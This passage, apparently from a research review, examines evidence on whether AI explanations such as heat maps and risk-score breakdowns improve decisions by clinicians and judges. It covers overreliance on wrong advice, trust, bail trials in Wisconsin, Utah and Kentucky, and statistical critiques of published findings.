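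*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

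The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI. For three of the next six, they also saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for the other three, predictions from a model with a systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The biased model's heat maps showed it relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

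Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well, was 68.3% to 77.8%. The table shows how their accuracy changed from that baseline.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
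| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. Most of the loss was in specificity, which means clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have.

Heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would have left more than a third of the harm.

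A real model might work well for most patients and badly for some. On these figures, predictions without heat maps would do more harm than good once the bias affected about 20% of patients. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. These are rough estimates from an online survey, and the clinicians weren't treating real patients. Radiologists might have understood the heat maps better than the hospital clinicians did.

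### Four outcomes that can move in different directions

Researchers use at least four measures to judge whether an explanation works: how much clinicians say they trust the AI, how often they agree with it, how often they diagnose correctly, and how often they do so when the AI is wrong. An explanation can raise the first three and lower the last. In a made-up example, suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and the AI is right about 90 of them.

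| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees with the AI | 82 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Doctor is right overall | 84 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Doctor is right when the AI is right | 78 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| Doctor is right when the AI is wrong | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) describe an experiment in which radiologists who saw heat maps made more accurate diagnoses than those who used a black-box system. However, the radiologists who saw heat maps were less likely to overrule incorrect outputs. Measuring only overall accuracy would make these explanations look successful without revealing this problem.

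A hospital might accept that trade-off if the AI's mistakes were rare and scattered. It should be more reluctant if the mistakes mainly affect one group, as when chest X-ray networks missed more disease in women and in patients on Medicaid. Doctors would then make better decisions on average but correct fewer of the errors that affect those patients.

### Do explanations increase trust?

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found 10 studies that measured clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the result depended on the explanation. Clear, concise explanations that related to clinical practice tended to increase trust, while complex or contradictory ones could reduce it.

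None of the 10 studies had a low risk of bias, and some measured trust in ways that make it hard to tell what caused it. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI results easier to understand were more willing to trust them. Understanding may lead to trust, but people who already trust a tool may also rate it as easier to understand.

Dermatologists have given similar reports. In a study of 116 clinicians, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) found that explanations increased the clinicians' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*).

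Clinicians may also trust a model only for particular tasks. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic. Explanations helped the psychologists trust the model, but only for low-risk work such as screening patients before an interview. The psychologists also wanted continuing evidence of how well the model performed.

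More trust is an improvement only if clinicians were trusting the AI too little. In one experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, 41 medical practitioners decided on chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

Doctors can also make too little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access could have asked it to explain its answers, but they gained almost nothing from having it.

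### Do explanations improve diagnosis?

Some of the best evidence that explanations help clinicians decide better comes from melanoma diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists examined 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and recognizing harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave detailed explanations than with a standard AI. If half the images showed melanomas, that would be about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images.

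This experiment made the right comparison, because both systems gave the dermatologists a diagnosis and only one explained it. Many studies instead compare an AI that explains its answers with no AI at all, so the measured benefit includes the effect of the answers themselves.

The problem affects the largest recent review of the subject, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026). The review collected 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Among studies that explicitly measured each outcome, trust rose in 24 of 33 and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34. But the baseline for performance could be either no AI or AI without explanations.

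One experiment in the review shows how much this matters. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions.

| | Accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% | |
| AI prediction | 87.7% | 5.2 points |
| AI prediction and heat map | 88.5% | 0.8 points |

The prediction produced most of the six-point gain, and the further gain from the heat map wasn't statistically significant. The review nevertheless cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect on performance. It also reports that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions because of the explanations were for the worse.

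Counting positive studies also gives an experiment on four clinicians the same weight as one on 45, and it doesn't show how large the benefits were. About two thirds of the studies had 10 clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias.

Some experiments also test only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation. When the advice is always right, anything that persuades people to follow it makes them more accurate, even if it would persuade them equally well to follow bad advice.

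More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In a breast cancer diagnosis experiment that Ud Din and colleagues considered relatively reliable, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed information, from a confidence score to maps showing the tumour's location. As the detail increased, their accuracy fell and they found the explanations harder to understand, although their trust did not change significantly.

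Results from real hospitals are scarce and inconsistent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one emergency department gave 45 physicians an AI's predictions with heat maps while they were treating patients. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate. The physicians received the predictions and heat maps together, so the result can't show whether better explanations would have helped. In another study, at three centres, an explainable system reportedly improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries.

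A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and co-authors pools effect sizes instead of counting successes, and covers human and AI teams in many fields besides medicine. According to Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the meta-analysis covered 370 results, about half of them from decisions where people received an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

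This is consistent with Rosenbacke and colleagues, since an explanation can increase trust without improving a decision. It is harder to reconcile with the imaging review, where 23 of 34 results were positive, but the choice of baseline probably accounts for much of the difference. A few well-designed explanations, such as those for melanoma, may help with particular tasks even if the average effect across all fields is close to zero.

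### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

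| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. Those suggestions were far more common than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the figures don't measure how much harm one would do.

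In another mammogram experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, some with heat maps and some with heat maps and numerical details. Ud Din and colleagues report that neither type of explanation reduced overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to explanations, not how well current software produces them.

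Only six studies in the imaging review explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found that they made them less safe, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the unfavourable studies, 10 clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

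Advice from a language model can be harder to dismiss because it usually includes fluent reasons. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and co-authors, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers gave half of the doctors advice with planted errors on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, even though all 44 had trained in AI literacy.

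*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a diagnostic AI in spoken consultations with simulated patients. The researchers expected the AI to make doctors more accurate overall but also to increase the number of wrong diagnoses that matched its suggestions, so they measured both.

Trials like these measure the effect of the advice as a whole, so they can't show whether the explanations made wrong advice more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most research on doctors and language models focuses on whether the diagnosis is correct and neglects the effect of the accompanying explanation.

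### When an explanation adds useful information

Guo and colleagues offer a theory of when explanations can help. Software computes an explanation from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the patient. An ideal decision-maker who had the data and the prediction would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract everything useful from the data.

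To estimate how much an explanation could contribute, they compare what a perfect statistician could achieve with and without it:

added information = best accuracy from the person's decision and the explanation − best accuracy from the person's decision alone

Suppose doctors are right about 80 of 100 patients, and a statistician who sees only their decisions can do no better. If the statistician could get 88 right by also using the explanations, the information in the explanations could lead to as many as eight more correct decisions. If the statistician still gets only 80 right, that information alone can't improve on the doctors' judgement. The explanations could still help indirectly, by prompting doctors to look at the patient's data again.

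For example, software may warn that a patient is deteriorating and list a fast heart rate as the reason. A nurse who knows that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom can use this explanation to see which part of the warning to doubt. An explanation that listed the patient's age and fever would be less useful, because the nurse would already have considered both.

Guo and colleagues applied the theory to two earlier experiments with members of the public. In the first, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). But highlighting random words also raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from the content of the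 explanations.

In the second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using in their decisions, so the researchers could have predicted this result before running the experiment.

Trials can test whether the content of an explanation matters by showing clinicians false explanations. If these help as much as real ones, the real ones don't help by informing clinicians. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used false explanations in 10 cases, shuffling the factors and their contributions to the recommended dose without telling the clinicians.

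The theory may also explain why specialists sometimes benefit less. In an experiment that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, marks on X-rays made 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate, but had no significant effect on 106 radiologists. Radiologists may already have seen what the marks pointed out. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because the physicians' result only just reached statistical significance and the radiologists' result was close to it.

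### When an explanation replaces checking

An explanation can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) recorded where 16 hospital staff looked while deciding whether to accept an AI's changes to a nursing schedule. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants. Each person considered six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

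| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the advice (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

The staff spent a smaller share of their time on the schedule, but the explanations had no significant effect on how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule. That would save time if the suggestions were good. But an explanation such as "reduction of overstaffing" gives only the purpose of a change. A manager would have to check the schedule to find out whether the change creates a problem elsewhere.

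The experiment can't show which interpretation is right. People with more text to read will naturally spend a larger share of their time on it, and the total time spent on the schedule did not change reliably. The researchers also didn't measure whether people accepted the right suggestions.

Doctors don't seem to examine explanations more closely when they most need to. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In interviews that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations that seemed long or redundant, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

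Members of the public behave similarly. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict which university students would drop out. In one task, the explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who saw it, 87% failed to follow it. The AI had agreed with their first answer each time, so they had little reason to read on.

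Explanations may not help clinicians catch mistakes, because a clinician who has no doubts about an output is unlikely to study the reasons for it, even if those reasons would reveal a fault.

### Asking clinicians to decide first

One remedy is to show the AI's answer only after the clinician has recorded a judgement. The clinician has to examine the patient without the AI's help, and any disagreement with the AI becomes obvious. Spillner and colleagues summarise several experiments on this approach, not all of them in medicine. In one, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. In another, the approach improved the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and co-authors found that designs that force people to think, including this one, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less.

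Satisfaction surveys could therefore lead a hospital to choose the wrong design. The extra step also takes time, so it suits a scheduled appointment better than an emergency. The FDA doubts that clinicians in an emergency can review the basis for the software's advice.

Other designs make clinicians compare possibilities. The two studies in the imaging review that found safer decisions both used such designs. In one, the software showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of marking the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the AI.

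Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples more promising than heat maps, but the evidence is still limited. The largest supporting study they cite had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, and the reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. These results don't show that doctors would make fewer mistakes.

Deciding first also offers little protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. When the AI agreed with their first answer, the students in the experiment spent about half as long on their final decision and changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

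Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of tumours and an AI misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same 2% of tumours. But a model that learned from radiologists' reports may have learned to miss the same tumours as radiologists. In the worst case, the radiologist would also miss every tumour that the AI missed, so both would miss the same 10%.

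## Do explanations change what judges decide and what defendants accept?

The main studies of real judges have tested risk scores and recommendations, not explanations. Judges who see a score shift their decisions somewhat towards its advice, but researchers have found little sign that the decisions improve. Experiments on explanations have mostly used members of the public. In a recent one, people imagined losing in court, and those who got an explanation trusted the process more and were less inclined to appeal, which is worrying if the ruling was wrong.

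### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for about half of first bail hearings. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and judges received the PSA only for even-numbered cases. The judge could release the arrested person on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit.

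The printout gave the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Together with the public points tables, it was close to a complete explanation. But judges saw no printout in the other half of cases, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) reported early results from 1,891 cases. Judges released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when they did not see the PSA, and 705 of 948 when they did. There were hints that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

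The final results showed clearer shifts. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity.

| Decision for people scoring 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

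These shifts did not significantly change the rate of new criminal activity, which was 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed hearings, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. The PSA did not sort people by risk very well in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If the 5% estimate is right, even a judge who understood every score perfectly could have prevented few crimes by setting bail differently.

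### Did judges make fewer mistakes?

A judge can err by releasing someone who then offends or by requiring cash bail from someone who would not have offended, and researchers can't count the second kind of mistake. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to compare the two groups anyway. For each group,

mistakes = released and offended + would not offend if released − released and did not offend

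where each term is a share of all the group's cases. The middle term is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. It therefore cancels out when one group's mistakes are subtracted from the other's.

For example, in the early data, judges without the PSA released 211 people who went on to offend and 494 who did not, which gives 22.4% − 52.4%, or −30.0%. With the PSA, they released 202 and 503, which gives 21.3% − 53.1%, or −31.8%. The PSA therefore appears to have prevented about 1.7 mistakes per 100 cases, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, using a slightly updated version of the data.

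Judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and 76% when they had. When they disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision. Following it automatically would have led to more mistakes about missed hearings and violent crime, largely by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. Replacing the judge with a language model of the time also gave worse results. The judges' departures from the PSA were therefore sensible on the whole, and an explanation that persuaded them to agree more often could have made their decisions worse.

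### A similar trial in Utah

In four Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision from the case file, without a hearing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests there, again with the PSA assigned at random. These judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. They released 18% of people without cash bail when they did not see the PSA and 24% when they did. When they saw a PSA recommendation for release without cash bail, they followed it only 28% of the time.

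Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks unnecessary bail is. Imai and colleagues compared judges' decisions with and without the PSA under many assumptions about the harms of bail and crime. The more weight they gave to the harm of cash bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked, and explaining a score to a judge cannot settle what that weight should be.

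They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Suppose two men each have a 40% risk of rearrest. Bail would make the first less likely to offend, but it would cause the second to lose his job without making anyone safer. An explanation could describe perfectly how each man came to have a 40% risk without showing the judge which man's risk bail would reduce.

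### Why judges depart from the advice

Judges frequently ignore the recommendations of pretrial tools, according to RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*. Some may not trust or understand the tools, and a better explanation could help them. Research on sentencing in Virginia suggests that judges also ignore recommendations because they have goals other than minimizing risk.

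In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score meant to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people with scores just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise have been very similar. Those just below it, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to custody, were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

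The score clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to custody received one. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

The clearest pattern was judges' leniency towards young people. Youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider the young less to blame. Using the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

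A judge who sees only "high risk" might imagine a long criminal record. An itemised explanation showing that most of the points come from being 19 could help the judge apply their own view of how much youth should count, but it would not necessarily reduce crime.

The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also detected no gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In its simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

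The 2019 version found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across Virginia. But in the courts where the score had the most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for White defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient towards White defendants than Black defendants with the same high score.

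### A recommendation can protect the judge

In June 2011, a Kentucky law took effect that added a recommendation for judges not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could use the change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

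After the change, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The law also made judges consider the risk levels, which some had previously ignored, so the advice did not cause all of the increase. Albright estimates that the advice alone increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% among people near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

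The rise was also about 15 points among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk, so the advice probably did not work by informing judges. Albright suggests that it protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can say that release was the recommended decision.

Judges may also value an explanation because a page of plausible factors gives them something to cite if a decision turns out badly, whether or not it improved the decision. If a study found that judges followed advice more often when it was explained, researchers would need to rule out this motive before concluding that the judges had understood the advice better.

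Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that the advice increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for White defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice. A state could therefore widen a racial gap even if it gave every judge the same score, advice and explanation.

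### Experiments with members of the public

Experiments are easier to run on members of the public than on judges. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published one in which people recruited online predicted how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score were still less accurate than the score alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's. Seeing the score also led them to estimate higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for White defendants. Like the court studies, this experiment tested the effect of a score rather than an explanation.

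Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of explanation in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people in the United States, half Black and half White, to grant or deny parole to a series of candidates. They took the candidates' criminal histories from ProPublica's COMPAS data and copied each one onto Black, White, male and female profiles, so that neither race nor sex predicted reoffending.

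Every participant made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with the advice plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group the bias harmed, and how much each factor contributed. It described the model as a whole and did not explain the advice about individual candidates.

The researchers simulated the advice instead of using a real AI. They made it right exactly half the time and created the charts from random numbers, so a chart could not help anyone tell good advice from bad. This gave them control over the experiment, but the results may not apply to advice that is usually right.

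Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout. The researchers also calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and on White candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 points without advice to 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and a chart. They concluded that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones.

### Could chance explain the smaller gaps?

Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with advice and a chart. In the 8 decisions made alone, each person judged four Black and four White candidates, so one extra mistake changed the gap by 25 points. The researchers also ignored the direction of each gap, so one person's 25-point gap against Black candidates and another's 25-point gap against White candidates average 25 points, not zero.

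Suppose participants have no bias and are right 60% of the time about everybody. If each judges n candidates from each group, the standard deviation of the gap (a measure of how much it varies by chance) is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

and the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is about 0.8 times that. For n = 4, this gives 0.8 × 0.346, or about 28 points. The formula is slightly too high for such small numbers. Working through every possible combination of right and wrong answers gives the exact figures in the fourth row.

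| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected by chance, with no bias | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Average gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |

Chance alone would have produced almost the same decline. The last two racial gaps are slightly below the chance figures, but with 48 participants, each of those averages could easily be off by about 3 points. The gap by sex fell in much the same way, although the charts covered only ethnic bias. If the decline came from the number of decisions, one would expect both gaps to fall similarly.

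Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation before the experiment and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation, in which the expected gap falls by about half even though nobody behaves differently. They could check by taking a balanced sample of 8 decisions from each participant's 32 and calculating the gap again. These gaps aren't evidence that the charts helped, although they may have.

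A similar problem affects the share of parole denials that were correct, which rose from 45% to 53% with advice and 63% with the chart. Half the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who was right about more than half of the candidates must also have been right in more than half of their denials. An average of 45% is therefore odd when overall accuracy was 60%. Perhaps the researchers counted people who denied parole to nobody in a group as having 0% correct denials. People would deny parole to nobody more often when they made fewer decisions, so this could produce the rise by itself.

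Reliance on the AI did not change significantly. Participants agreed with the advice 59% of the time without the charts and 57% with them. They correctly identified the amount of bias in 65% of cases and its direction in 60%, and they rated the version with charts as harder to use.

### Trust and appeals after an unfavourable ruling

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had used AI to help reach a decision against them, according to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group learned how the AI worked in general, a second learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

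On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the explanation of the recommendation.

These changes are large, but the participants had not actually lost anything. A real litigant facing prison or eviction might care less about how the software worked. Even with an explanation, participants still leaned towards appealing, with an average intention above the midpoint of the scale.

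The two explanations had similar effects on appeals, although only the second told people anything about their own case. A general description of the AI does little to help someone find a mistake in a particular ruling. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of fair treatment, especially of being respected.

People who lose in court deserve respect, and a court shows them some when it explains its decision. But an inaccurate explanation might make them feel just as respected as an accurate one. If so, a court could increase trust with a well-written explanation that misdescribes what the software did.

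### Are fewer appeals a good thing?

An explanation that prevents a hopeless appeal saves the litigant money and avoids delaying other people's cases. But if explanations are supposed to help people contest errors, a good one should make some people more likely to appeal.

The total number of appeals can't show which of these is happening. Suppose a court rules against 100 people, and 20 of the rulings are wrong.

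| | No explanation | Explanation that only reassures | Explanation that reveals errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | 48 | 36 | 29 |
| Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| All appeals | 60 | 45 | 45 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. The reassuring one raises the number of wrong rulings left unchallenged from 8 to 11, while the other lowers it to 4. A court could not distinguish the two by counting appeals or surveying people about their trust.

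The Dublin researchers varied the explanation but not whether the ruling was correct, so their results fit either column. Reassurance is the more likely reading because the general explanation had a similar effect, even though it gave people no information that would help them recognise a wrong ruling.
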